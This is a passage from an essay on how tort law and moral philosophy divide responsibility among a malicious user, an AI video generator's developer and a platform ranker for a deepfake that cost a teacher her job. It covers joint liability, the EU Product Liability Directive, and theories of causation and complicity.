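States differ widely on joint liability. In Arkansas, each defendant owes only its own share, according to a state-by-state chart from the law firm White and Williams, while other states keep full joint liability. The *Restatement (Third)* therefore sets out five alternative schemes for indivisible harm and leaves the choice to state law. Vandall, an American law professor, criticized the Restatement's apportionment volume as a "thinly veiled attempt" to achieve tort reform through judges where legislatures would not pass it.

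But section 14 of the same volume favours victims under every one of those schemes. Someone who is liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. The drafters' comment, which Harris quotes, explains that a jury will tend to put most of the fault on the deliberate wrongdoer, who "often will be insolvent". Without the rule, the careless defendant would then pay very little for neglecting the one precaution it had a duty to take.

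Deliberate misuse of a generator fits this rule closely, because malicious users are the main reason for checking prompts. In a state that otherwise divides damages into shares, the developer would owe $72,500 under section 14, which is its own $32,500 plus the user's $40,000. It would not owe the platform's $27,500, because the section adds only the deliberate wrongdoer's share. The teacher would therefore have less security than under full joint liability, where either company could owe her all the damages.

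Section 14 also avoids the argument over whether anyone can compare malice with carelessness. The jury in Christi Veazey's case could have given most of the fault to the man who raped her, and Southmark would still have owed the whole $180,000. Without such a rule, juries that want a victim to receive enough money may have to exaggerate the careless defendant's fault. Bublick cites a Phoenix case in which an emergency operator gave a domestic violence call too low a priority and the caller's attacker committed murder. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the city and 25 per cent on the killer. A verdict like that helps the family, but few people would agree that the city was more to blame than the killer.

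The case of Brandon Teena, a transgender man murdered in Nebraska in 1993, shows how much the rule can change what a defendant owes. He reported to the county sheriff that two men had raped him, and the sheriff neither arrested them nor protected him. Within a week or so they killed him. In his mother's suit, a trial judge assigned 85 per cent of the $80,000 in non-economic damages to the murderers and ordered the county to pay only about $17,400 in all. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the division because state law did not allow a court to divide damages between negligent and deliberate wrongdoers.

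Courts have disagreed about section 14. In the Indiana case about the murdered motel guest, the state's Court of Appeals adopted it in 2012, which would have made the owner liable for 99 per cent of the $2.07 million loss, or about $2.05 million. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected it the following year and left him owing $41,400. The legislature had ended joint liability in return for letting partly careless victims recover damages, and it had also barred defendants from claiming contribution. The judges thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay the murderer's share when he had no right to recover the money. This reasoning depends on Indiana's statute and has much less force where defendants can claim contribution. Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee had already refused to let careless defendants use a foreseeable criminal's fault to reduce the damages they owed.

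Section 14 would not cover every complaint against the two companies. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a driver deliberately rams a woman's car and a defective airbag fails to open. The manufacturer owes only its own share, because airbags protect people from crashes in general, not specifically from malicious drivers. Bublick points out that if the woman had skidded into a tree instead, the manufacturer would have owed her full damages for the same defect and injury. Similarly, if the teacher complains that the ranker favours shocking posts, that carelessness promotes rumours, honest mistakes and gore as well as malicious fakes, so the platform would probably owe only its $27,500. The developer would still owe $72,500, and the teacher would be paid in full if both companies were solvent.

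Her complaint that the platform ignored her reports is harder to classify. It concerns one deliberate fake, which suggests section 14 applies. But Bublick reads the section as covering carelessness before a deliberate wrong, not after it. On that reading, an employer that fails to protect a petrol station attendant from robbers owes the robbers' share, but one that fails to take the wounded attendant to hospital does not. The platform could say the user had already done the wrong when her reports arrived. She could reply that the wrong was still going on, because each new viewer repeats the injury. Her reply seems stronger, because the platform could have stopped further harm of the same kind.

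The *Restatement* also excludes some kinds of claim, including defamation, invasion of privacy, statutory claims and many claims for purely economic loss. Those are the claims the teacher is most likely to bring. A judge could still borrow the principle of section 14, since the reasons for it apply equally to libel, but the *Restatement* does not call for this.

### The European directive

European law takes the joint approach for defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, requires member states to let victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). A 1985 directive still covers older products, so the new one will not help the women whose pictures Grok altered last winter.

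Article 4 defines software as a product, whether the company charges for it or gives it away, and the preamble lists AI systems as an example. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account its reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. The effect of other products matters for a composed AI system, because a developer can easily foresee that people will post its clips on platforms with rankers. It is less certain that "reasonably foreseeable use" includes malicious use. The preamble's examples of foreseeable misuse are a machine operator losing concentration and the behaviour of children, and neither example involves intent to harm.

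A product can have several liable makers. Suppose a small company builds a video app on another firm's model, and the model has no protection against fakes of real people. The app's maker is liable for the defective component, and so is the model's maker, unless it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. If the app's maker had switched off a filter that the model's maker supplied, the model's maker would have a good defence. In the teacher's case, neither the video generator's maker nor the platform built the other's system into its own, so she would have to show separately that the generator and the ranker were defective.

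Under Article 12, companies that are liable for the same damage can each owe all of it, and the one that pays may pursue the others under national law. Article 13, which bears more directly on deliberate misuse, says that a company's liability does not shrink because someone else's act also caused the damage, although it may shrink if the victim was at fault. A developer therefore could not reduce what it owes by the user's 40 or 80 per cent. It could still deny that the defect caused the damage, for instance because the user would have got the clip from another company. But if the victim faces excessive technical difficulty in proving the causal link even after the company has disclosed its evidence, and shows that the link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

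The teacher lost her job because her school believed a lie, and Article 6 does not cover a lost job or a lost reputation. It covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for things used for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under the preamble, purely economic loss and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves.

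She could qualify if the clip made her ill. If a doctor diagnosed depression, the directive would cover her treatment and the pay she lost through illness. But the developer would argue that she had no pay to lose, because the school had already dismissed her. Compensation for her suffering would depend on national law. The directive would probably cover a small part of her $100,000, and she would have to seek the rest through defamation, privacy or ordinary negligence claims, which the directive still allows.

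Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will probably be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by August. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. The directive aims for uniform rules, but a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found differences that could affect a victim like the teacher. The Dutch draft did not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, which might let her claim for distress without a diagnosis. The German draft allowed compensation for non-material harm under general civil law.

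### A small share and a full bill

The best-known complaint about joint liability concerns *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), in which a woman was hurt on a Florida amusement ride when her fiancé drove his small car into the back of hers. The jury gave him 85 per cent of the fault, her 14 per cent and Disney 1 per cent. Disney had to pay 86 per cent of her $75,000 loss, or $64,500, although she was fourteen times as much at fault as the company. FindLaw's *Apportionment of Liability* gives the general objection that joint liability made sense when only blameless victims could sue, but once careless victims can recover too, it is harder to explain why a defendant only slightly at fault should pay all the damages with no practical hope of repayment.

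The teacher's case avoids the worst of this, because she did nothing careless. If the companies do not pay her in full, she bears the rest of the loss, though she is the only person not at fault. A company whose share is 1 per cent because its carelessness was trivial should perhaps not have been liable at all, and a court can decide that before it divides responsibility. But a company that left out an obvious safeguard may also get a small share, only because the user behaved so much worse.

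Many legislatures have answered the objection with thresholds. In Texas a defendant now owes the whole only if its share exceeds 50 per cent, and in Wisconsin only if it reaches 51. These thresholds protect Disney, but also almost every careless company in a case of deliberate misuse, since neither the developer nor the platform comes near 50 per cent on either set of shares. Lower thresholds give arbitrary results. ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability*, a list of state laws kept by an American group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, records a 1987 Texas rule under which a defendant owed everything if its share exceeded 10 per cent and the victim was free of fault. At exactly 10 per cent each, the teacher's two companies would have owed $10,000 apiece, and at 11 per cent either could have owed $100,000. Exempting failures to guard against deliberate wrongs from the threshold would avoid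 most of these problems and still protect Disney, because its customer's fiancé was only careless.

Critics also say that the rule encourages lawyers to pursue whoever is richest. Wealth does affect whom they sue, since a suit against an insolvent user produces nothing, but wealth alone doesn't make anyone liable. The teacher still has to prove that a company was careless, or in Europe that its product was defective, and that this caused her loss. There is a real danger that jurors will find carelessness on thin evidence because a large company can afford the damages. Judges can guard against that by dismissing weak claims, whereas a rule of shares also reduces what plaintiffs recover on strong ones. A large company can also insure itself and spread the cost over its customers, which a teacher who has lost her job cannot do.

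The more serious worry is that developers will withdraw useful tools or cripple them, but in a negligence system joint liability raises costs only for careless developers, because those that take reasonable care owe nothing. In the example of the generator with 100 damaging clips a year, a developer that went without the $3 million filter owed only $1 million a year under a 10 per cent share. If it and an equally careless platform must cover an insolvent user's share, it owes $50,000 a clip, or $5 million a year, so the filter is cheaper.

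This arithmetic depends on courts setting the standard of care correctly. Kornhauser and Revesz, two law and economics scholars whom Bublick cites, showed that joint liability gives efficient incentives when courts do this. If a developer cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable, a possible bill of $100,000 for each clip gives it a strong reason to refuse every request that names a real person, including requests for satire and news. Bublick also notes that another scholar, Wright, thinks making a careless defendant pay for everything deters too much.

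The European rules protect developers less against this, because taking care is not a defence to a claim about a defective product. Under the directive, a company can avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Most of the draft laws that Covington compared keep that defence, although Finland's does not. The defence would be of little use to a generator company today, since the whole industry knows that people make fakes of real people. A larger company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to claim repayment from the small firm, and the directive enforces that agreement, although the German and Slovak drafts leave the provision out. The victim can still sue the small firm for everything, because no contract between companies can reduce what they owe her.

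## The view that responsibility is not a fixed sum

Whether a state uses shares or joint liability, a jury usually first divides the fault into percentages that must add up to 100. Some philosophers object to this because they doubt that blame comes in a fixed amount. Some of them also doubt that one cause of an injury can be more of a cause than another.

### Whether some causes count for more

People often call a driver's drunkenness more of a cause of a crash than the rain. Kaiserman's *Causal Contribution* (2016) answers "yes and no" to whether causation has degrees. His doctoral thesis, *Cause and Context* (2016), distinguishes three meanings of "more of a cause". One is that a cause produces a larger part of the harm, as when one firm breaks a £400 contract and another breaks a £100 one. Another is that a cause makes a bigger difference. Imperial ambition made a bigger difference to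 the First World War than rigid mobilisation timetables did, if the timetables only made the war longer and worse.

Kaiserman illustrates the remaining meaning with a company committee that votes unanimously to keep some old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the other three members have one each, so a majority is three votes. No member caused a separate part of the injury, and none could have changed the result alone. Yet the chair seems to have contributed more than the others.

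Kaiserman compares causing a harm with surrounding a tree. When two people join hands around a trunk, they surround it together, and it makes no sense to say that one of them surrounds it "more". But the one with longer arms contributes more to the surrounding. Likewise, one cause of a harm can't cause it more than another does, but it can contribute more to it.

His measure applies to a group of causes that were sufficient together but would not have been if any were removed. Each cause's contribution is the probability of the harm given that cause, divided by the sum of these probabilities for the group. If every committee member is equally likely to vote either way, the injury has an 87.5 per cent chance once the chair has voted for the motion, and a 62.5 per cent chance once an ordinary member has. When the chair and one member together provide the three votes, the chair therefore contributes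 87.5 ÷ 150, or 58 per cent, and the member 42 per cent.

Suppose a loss like the teacher's had a 30 per cent chance given that this user set out to ruin her, 2 per cent given that the generator was available without a filter, and 1 per cent given the way the ranker worked. The user would then contribute about 91 per cent, the generator 6 and the ranker 3. The formula ignores malice, but the user still has the largest share because someone determined to ruin her would probably have found a way. But Kaiserman accepts that the figures depend on what we take for granted. A developer deciding whether to add a filter should take malicious users for granted. If we do the same, the user is left out of the calculation, and the generator and ranker together account for the whole harm.

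The philosopher Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2020) that causal contributions only appear to come in degrees. She was responding to a debate about war, in which some philosophers argue that soldiers may attack enemy soldiers but not enemy civilians because civilians contribute too little to an unjust war. That argument requires contributions to come in degrees. Sartorio argues that if they did, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them, such as how close a cause comes to being enough for the result, or how close it comes to being necessary for it. She adds that these measures sometimes conflict and that no principle can settle which is right.

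In her summary of the article *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio uses the example of a bean dish. The dish is mostly black beans, but any other beans would have done. It contains only a little cilantro, but no other herb would have given it its taste. The beans contribute more by the standard of sufficiency and the cilantro by the standard of necessity, and Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributes more overall.

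The companies in the teacher's case could have the same argument, each choosing the standard that makes its own part look smaller. A convincing clip without a ranker costs her $20,000 and a crude clip with a ranker costs her $10,000, so the generator comes closer to being enough to cause the harm by itself. But if several companies sell equally good generators and only one platform reaches the parents at her school, the ranker is harder to replace.

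One reply is that causation can come in degrees even if different ways of measuring it conflict. One city can cover more land than another but have fewer people, and we can still compare their areas. *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, a response to Sartorio, gives the example of Clement, who gets drunk on moonshine and light beer. The moonshine seems to be more of a cause by either of Sartorio's standards. Her argument is therefore weak as an objection to degrees of causation in clear cases, but strong as an objection to expecting a single measure to settle close disputes between a developer and a platform.

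Even a good measure of causal contribution might not matter much to liability. Victor Tadros, a legal philosopher, accepts that someone can contribute to a threat by causing part of it, as Kaiserman notes. But in "Causal Contributions and Liability" (2018), Tadros mostly doubts that the size of a contribution makes an important difference to how much harm a person is liable to suffer to avert the threat. He has also argued that people who are culpable enough can sometimes be liable to be harmed to avert threats they are not responsible for at all. Tadros was writing about defensive force, not compensation, but his doubt applies to the teacher's case too, because a platform that ignores her reports has behaved badly whether the ranker contributed 3 per cent or 30 per cent.

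### The pie fallacy

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that people don't become less responsible for an outcome merely because others are responsible for it too. Kaiserman calls the opposite belief the "pie fallacy", since it treats responsibility as a pie in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. Some therapists use the same picture to treat guilt, asking patients to draw a pie chart of everyone responsible for a painful event to show them how small their own slice is.

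Kaiserman holds that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them. The relevant facts are how much the act contributed, how freely the person acted, and whether the person could have foreseen the result. Other people can affect these things, for example by drugging someone so that he loses control, but their own guilt is not itself a factor in how responsible he is.

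Three shootings, adapted from cases by the philosopher Sara Bernstein, test this claim. In the first, an assassin kills a man with a single bullet. In the second, two assassins fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the man. In the third, two assassins fire at a man so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. The first assassin does and intends the same thing each time. Zimmerman thinks he is equally responsible in all three cases. Kaiserman agrees about the first two, because a second fatal bullet doesn't make the first any less a cause of the death, but thinks the assassin is less responsible for the tough man's death because his shot only helped to cause it.

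Bernstein uses such cases to argue that causal contributions can differ. If the shooters' minds and actions are alike and one still seems more responsible, the difference must lie in what each shot did. But she concludes that the causal ideas we use to judge responsibility are partly indeterminate, and that no leading theory of causation captures the differences that matter. Her work therefore gives little reason to expect that a developer's responsibility can be stated as an exact percentage.

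The $75,000 of the teacher's loss that required all three contributors resembles the tough man's death, so on Kaiserman's view the user is only partly responsible for it. This need not reduce the user's blame, because Kaiserman separates blame from responsibility for an outcome. The assassin, who did not know that his victim was tough, may deserve as much blame as if his bullet had been enough. The user has even less of an excuse, since he posted the clip hoping that the platform would spread it.

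The same separation protects the teacher's claim against the developer. If blame has a fixed total, the developer's share falls as the user's conduct gets worse. Without a fixed total, the user can be wholly to blame for the malice and the developer wholly to blame for the missing filter. Justice Watson needed something like this view in the *Veazey* case when he called the rapist 100 per cent at fault. Juries can rarely assign blame this way, and in the mock-juror experiment, jurors had to give any fault they took away from the AI system to somebody else.

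Kaiserman also gives a different explanation of why an intervening act can matter. Someone plants a bomb, the fuse goes out, and a passing enemy of the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible than if the fuse had kept burning. That seems equally true if lightning relights the fuse, and guilt can't pass to lightning. The reason must be that planting the bomb was no longer enough to kill. By the same reasoning, a generator's developer may be less responsible because releasing the product did not by itself hurt the teacher, but the user's guilt doesn't reduce the developer's.

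### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a measure that has no fixed total. These two computer scientists start from the idea that something can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, provided that the outcome would have depended on it in suitably different circumstances. A party's degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. A party that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores one sixth. The scores add up to 6 in the close election and to less than 2 in the landslide.

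The measure applies to outcomes that either happen or don't, so the teacher's loss needs a threshold. Suppose the outcome is a loss of more than $50,000. She would lose nothing without the user, $10,000 without the generator, and $20,000 without the ranker. Each was necessary for the outcome, so each scores 1 and the total is 3. Other thresholds give different results.

| Outcome | User | Generator | Ranker | Total |
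|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss above $8,000 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 2 |
| Loss above $15,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss above $50,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

For a loss above $8,000, either the generator or the ranker is enough to help the user cause it, so each matters only when the other is absent. For a loss above $15,000, the ranker scores 0, because a convincing clip causes that much loss without it and a crude clip never does. A platform's lawyer would therefore want to describe the harm as "losing more than $15,000", while the developer's lawyer would prefer "losing anything at all".

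Now suppose the user posts the clip on two platforms and both rankers spread it to the same large audience at the same time. Either ranker alone would have pushed the loss above $50,000, so k is 1 for each ranker and each scores one half. The user and the generator still score 1, because the rankers could not have caused the loss without a convincing clip and someone to post it. With ten such platforms, each ranker would score a tenth.

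The result changes if the second ranker was only a backup, which would have picked up the clip had the first platform not shown it, but in fact showed it to nobody. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy scores 0 because his rock never hit the bottle, and so would the backup ranker. The first ranker scores 1 if we may imagine removing it while the second platform still shows the clip to nobody, as actually happened. If we reject that as unrealistic, because the second platform would have stepped in, we have to change the second platform as well, and the first ranker scores one half.

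Telling a backup from a real contributor requires evidence that would differ between the two. Halpern's later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), compares this to a trial of two gunmen, where the side the bullet entered shows whose shot was fatal. For the teacher, the equivalent would be platform records showing where her head teacher and the complaining parents watched the clip.

On the three shootings, the measure disagrees with both philosophers.

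| Shooting | Zimmerman | Kaiserman | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | Full | Full | 1 |
| Two, either bullet enough | Full | Full | ½ |
| Two, both bullets necessary | Full | Partial | 1 |

Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy, which treats responsibility as a fixed sum to be divided, because their measure gives an assassin a lower score when somebody else also fires a fatal shot. The charge is partly unfair, since their scores have no fixed total. But it is hard to see why a platform that recklessly promoted the clip should be half as responsible because another platform did the same. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. Engineers would find criticality useful, because a system with no single critical component can survive the failure of any one part, but it is a poor guide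 to blame.

The measure also doesn't account for the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a score of one half and propose weights so that the first person scores more. But the porch would have held if either person had dumped nothing, so by their own definition both score 1, whatever the weights. The user, generator and ranker likewise each score 1 for the teacher's loss above $50,000.

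### Why damages still have a total

Compensation has a fixed total even if blame does not, because the teacher can recover her loss only once. Punishment is more like blame, since a judge can give two murderers a full life sentence each, and a regulator can fine two companies for the same episode.

To turn the scores into compensation, a court would have to rescale them, because unlike Shapley values they don't add up to the loss. Rescaling makes responsibility a fixed sum again. For a $100,000 loss, three scores of 1 would make the user, developer and platform each owe $33,333. If there were two platforms whose rankers each scored one half, the platforms would owe $16,667 each, and the user and developer would still owe $33,333 each. Rescaling can also make a malicious user pay the same as a careless developer, which almost nobody would accept.

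Under joint liability, this problem arises only when the defendants settle with each other. Chockler and Halpern note that their responsibility scores don't match this rule. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together, each gets a score of one half, but the owner can collect the full $100 from Suzy if Billy is broke.

Kaiserman takes the opposite view in "Partial Liability", the last chapter of *Cause and Context*. He argues that tort law exists to correct the injustice that one person has done to another, not to spread losses or punish wrongdoers, so defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the harm. If drunkenness contributed 60 per cent to a crash and a rainstorm 40, a passenger who lost $100,000 would recover $60,000, because no one is liable for the rainstorm's share. Payments therefore need not add up to the loss. The proposal is consistent,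 but it has the main fault of several liability. If the user contributed 91 per cent and the other two defendants 6 and 3, and the user were insolvent, the teacher would recover $9,000.

Chockler and Halpern also show how compensation could reflect uncertainty. Joe sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and the neighbour catches one that costs him $300. The chance that the spraying made the difference is one in three, which suggests damages of $100. Under the usual rule Joe would owe nothing, because he probably did not cause the cold. The same approach would make the developer owe $36,000 instead of nothing if a filter had a 40 per cent chance of stopping the teacher's enemy, and $54,000 instead of $90,000 if the chance were 60 per cent.

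### Whether everyone is then to blame for everything

Without a fixed total, the list of responsible people seems able to grow without limit. The user's parents and the shop that sold the laptop were both necessary for the teacher's loss, so each could score 1 alongside the user. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes a similar problem with failures to act. A doctor forgets to treat a patient, and 99 other doctors in the hospital could have treated him but didn't. If the model includes them, a simple definition makes all 100 doctors causes of his illness. If everybody is fully responsible, the word no longer helps people decide whom to sue, and a careless company can avoid blame by pointing to everyone else.

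The reply is that causing a harm is not enough for blame. The parents and the shop did nothing wrong, so they are not to blame, however high they score. Only one of the 100 doctors had the job of treating the patient, so the others are not to blame either. Similarly, the developer has a duty to take care over what its generator makes, but a rival company that had no part in the clip has no such duty to the teacher. The psychologists Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), who based a model of everyday judgements on Chockler and Halpern's measure, note that people can see marksmen as causes of a death without blaming them, for instance when the person they shot would otherwise have endangered their colleagues.

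Blame also depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's "degree of blame" as the responsibility score that person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullet. The man with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame of one tenth. A court can replace what a person believed with what they should have known, as it would for a doctor who never checked whether a drug was dangerous for his patient. If the platform had reason to give the clip a 1 per cent chance of being a ruinous fake before the teacher's first report and an 80 per cent chance afterwards, its blame for continuing to spread the clip rises from about 0.01 to 0.8.

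A further definition brings in the cost of avoiding the harm. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare what a person did with what he could have done instead. They take the amount by which the person believed the alternative would have lowered the probability of harm, and multiply it by

(N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

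where N reflects how much cost should count as an excuse. A larger N makes the same cost a weaker excuse, so N should be large when lives are at stake.

Suppose the user expected the clip to have a 90 per cent chance of ruining the teacher and would have lost nothing by not posting it. The user's blame is then 0.9. The developer could have used the $3 million filter that stops two thirds of damaging clips. If N is the $9 million of loss that the generator adds each year in that example, the developer's blame is ⅔ × 6 ÷ 9, or 0.44. It would be close to 0 if a filter were impossibly expensive for the developer. If the platform could have cut the chance of the teacher's dismissal from 90 to 40 per cent by checking one report, at almost no cost, its blame is 0.5. These figures add up to 1.84 and need not add up to any set total, but they still rank the user first, the platform second and the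 developer third.

These scores don't account for intention. Someone who posted the clip carelessly, with the same expectation of harm, would score the same 0.9 as someone who wanted to ruin her, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Choosing N is also a moral decision, much like a jury's choice of percentages.

The reply works least well for crowds. Suppose that 1,001 people reshare the clip and that any 501 of them would have been enough to get the teacher dismissed. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each person a responsibility of 1/501, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's gives each person blame close to 0 if everyone expects the others to share the clip anyway. No one person could have prevented the dismissal by holding back. Zimmerman would not let the size of the crowd excuse any of them, and that seems right for people who shared the clip knowing it was fake,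 because they tried to hurt her and together they succeeded.

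## The view that the kind of contribution matters most

Some philosophers and lawyers hold that the kind of contribution someone makes to a harm matters more than its size. On their view, harming someone, helping another person to do it, making it possible and failing to stop it are different wrongs. A viewer who shares the fake clip to hurt the teacher has joined in the user's wrong, even though no single reshare was necessary for her loss. The sale of the user's laptop was necessary, but the shop that sold it has not joined in the wrong. Giving the developer a percentage of the responsibility would then leave out the kind of contribution it made, which on this view is the most important fact about its role.

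### Helping someone else do wrong

Complicity is responsibility for taking part in a wrong that another person, the principal, carries out. Criminal courts convict accomplices of the crime itself, although the principal chose freely to commit it. The American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish gave the best-known explanation in a 1985 article, "Complicity, Cause and Blame". According to Capps's University of Chicago dissertation, Kadish treats complicity as a separate ground of liability, which the law needs because the principal's act counts as an intervening cause.

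Complicity is a separate ground of liability with a stricter mental requirement. People can commit manslaughter through gross carelessness, but they normally become accomplices only by helping on purpose or at least knowingly. In a later paper, Kadish asked whether reckless help could be enough. The answer matters for AI companies because they may ignore an obvious risk of crime without wanting one to happen.

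Other philosophers think complicity is itself a form of causing. Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that if I pay a hitman and he kills my enemy, my payment caused the killing, although he chose freely. Only the hitman is a killer, though, because killing means causing a death other than through someone else's killing. The same is true of torture and deceit. Accomplices also make a difference to the world, but they make it through the principal, by procuring a wrong, enabling it or failing to prevent it. Gardner defended this range of forms again in *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008). By this reasoning, the user deceived the school and the developer at most helped, and a bigger contribution from the generator would not turn that help into deceit.

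Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied that an accomplice need not make any difference. His earlier book, *Complicity* (2000), holds people accountable for what a group does if they intend to do their part in it. He discusses the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and almost none of them individually affected the result. Unlike a numerical score, his account gives a reason to blame those of the 1,001 resharers who meant to get the teacher dismissed.

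Kutz tests the idea on a 1987 New Zealand case. Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside. The appeal court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over, so it convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz argues that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice, even though the burglars didn't know he was there and never needed a warning. For Kutz, it is enough that Larkin acted with the right state of mind and did something that could have helped. Gardner disagrees because he thinks help that has no effect on the principal is only a failed attempt to help.

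Kutz and Gardner would both reject the defence that the user would have got the clip somewhere else, which almost every generator company could raise. For Kutz, an accomplice need not have changed the outcome. Gardner compares the defence to an arms dealer's claim that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer has to justify his own sales. He could point to his rivals' sales only if he had sold weapons in order to prevent theirs, and he did not. Under the "but for" test, however, the teacher's claim against the developer could fail because the user would have got the clip elsewhere.

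In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that people are complicit in a wrong if they knowingly contribute to it, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose or act jointly with him. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible they were for contributing, how much they contributed and how far they shared the purpose. To judge the contribution, Lepora and Goodin consider whether it was essential, how central and how close to the wrong it was, and whether anyone could have reversed it. They distinguish contributors from co-principals, who plan or carry out the wrong together, and from people who only look away or forgive it afterwards.

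### Making harm possible

In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish doing, allowing and enabling harm by how a person's conduct is connected to the harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains the test with a cart on a hill. If Sue pushes the cart and it injures Bill at the bottom, she does harm, because she acted and a complete physical process runs from her push to his injury. If the cart is already rolling and she could block it with a rock but doesn't, she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm, because she acted but no complete process runs from her to Bill. Barry and Øverland think that an enabler has to accept a greater burden to protect the victim than someone who merely allowed the harm, but a smaller one than someone who did it.

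Handing over the means of harm also counts as enabling. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictator who uses them to terrorise his people. He regards knowingly supplying such means as a particularly bad way to contribute to harm. Some philosophers think enabling harm is no worse than allowing it, but *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling is harder to justify, partly because people reasonably rely on certain obstacles to harm staying in place.

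Woollard accepts much of this but doubts the physical test of energy and momentum. In one case, Bob drives away Victor's own car, which would have stopped a boulder from crushing Victor. She thinks Bob has done harm, even though he only removed an obstacle, because Victor was using his own property to protect himself. She also points out that a bank transfer or a new law can be a link in an unbroken sequence without any push or pull. The clip likewise injured the teacher without striking her. The physical test therefore can't classify the generator, but the comparison with arms sales still can.

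*Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, reports three experiments on how ordinary people see such cases. Two gave evidence that people treat removing an obstacle as a separate category, neither doing nor allowing harm. In the third, on who should pay compensation, people treated culpable enablers more like those who had done the harm and innocent enablers more like those who had allowed it. These results support a separate category but weaken the claim that the kind of contribution matters most, because two people who contribute in the same way can owe very different amounts depending on what each of them knew.

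### The teacher's case, one fact at a time

The user is the principal on every account, because the user lied about the teacher to ruin her. The school and the parents who shared the clip as a warning believed it, so they are not complicit in the lie, although they may have been careless. Viewers who knew it was fake and shared it anyway repeated the lie themselves, and they also took part in the user's wrong on Kutz's account.

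The two companies are harder to classify. In the first row of the table, the developer has a reasonable filter and has heard nothing about this user. The next two rows each change one fact about the developer, and the last row covers the ranker's operator.

| Facts | Gardner | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin | Barry and Øverland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knows nothing of this user | Contributed, but can probably justify it | Not an accomplice | Not complicit | Innocent enabler |
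| Someone has warned the developer about this user, and it keeps serving the account | Accomplice unless it has a good justification | Depends on whether knowledge is enough | Complicit | Culpable enabler |
| Developer advertises the abusive use | Accomplice | Accomplice | Complicit, with more blame for the shared purpose | Culpable enabler |
| Ranker's operator has a complaint about this video and keeps recommending it | Accomplice unless it has a good justification | Depends on whether knowledge is enough | Complicit in the later spread | Culpable enabler at least |

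If 100 clips in ten million ruin someone, the developer in the first row can be nearly certain that its product will ruin somebody this year. But it doesn't know which user is planning what, and it would have to stop serving all its users to be sure of not helping. On Gardner's view, the developer has made a causal contribution that it must justify, and the tool's value to honest users, together with a reasonable filter, is probably enough to justify it.

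The accounts disagree most about the warning. For Lepora and Goodin, it is enough to make the developer complicit, because the developer now contributes knowingly. It would probably be enough in Britain too, where, as Kutz described the law in 2007, accomplices only had to know that their act would tend to help a crime. The dominant American rule requires more. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand said that accomplices must take part in a venture as something they wish to bring about. A developer that keeps a troublesome account open for the subscription fee doesn't wish the teacher any harm.

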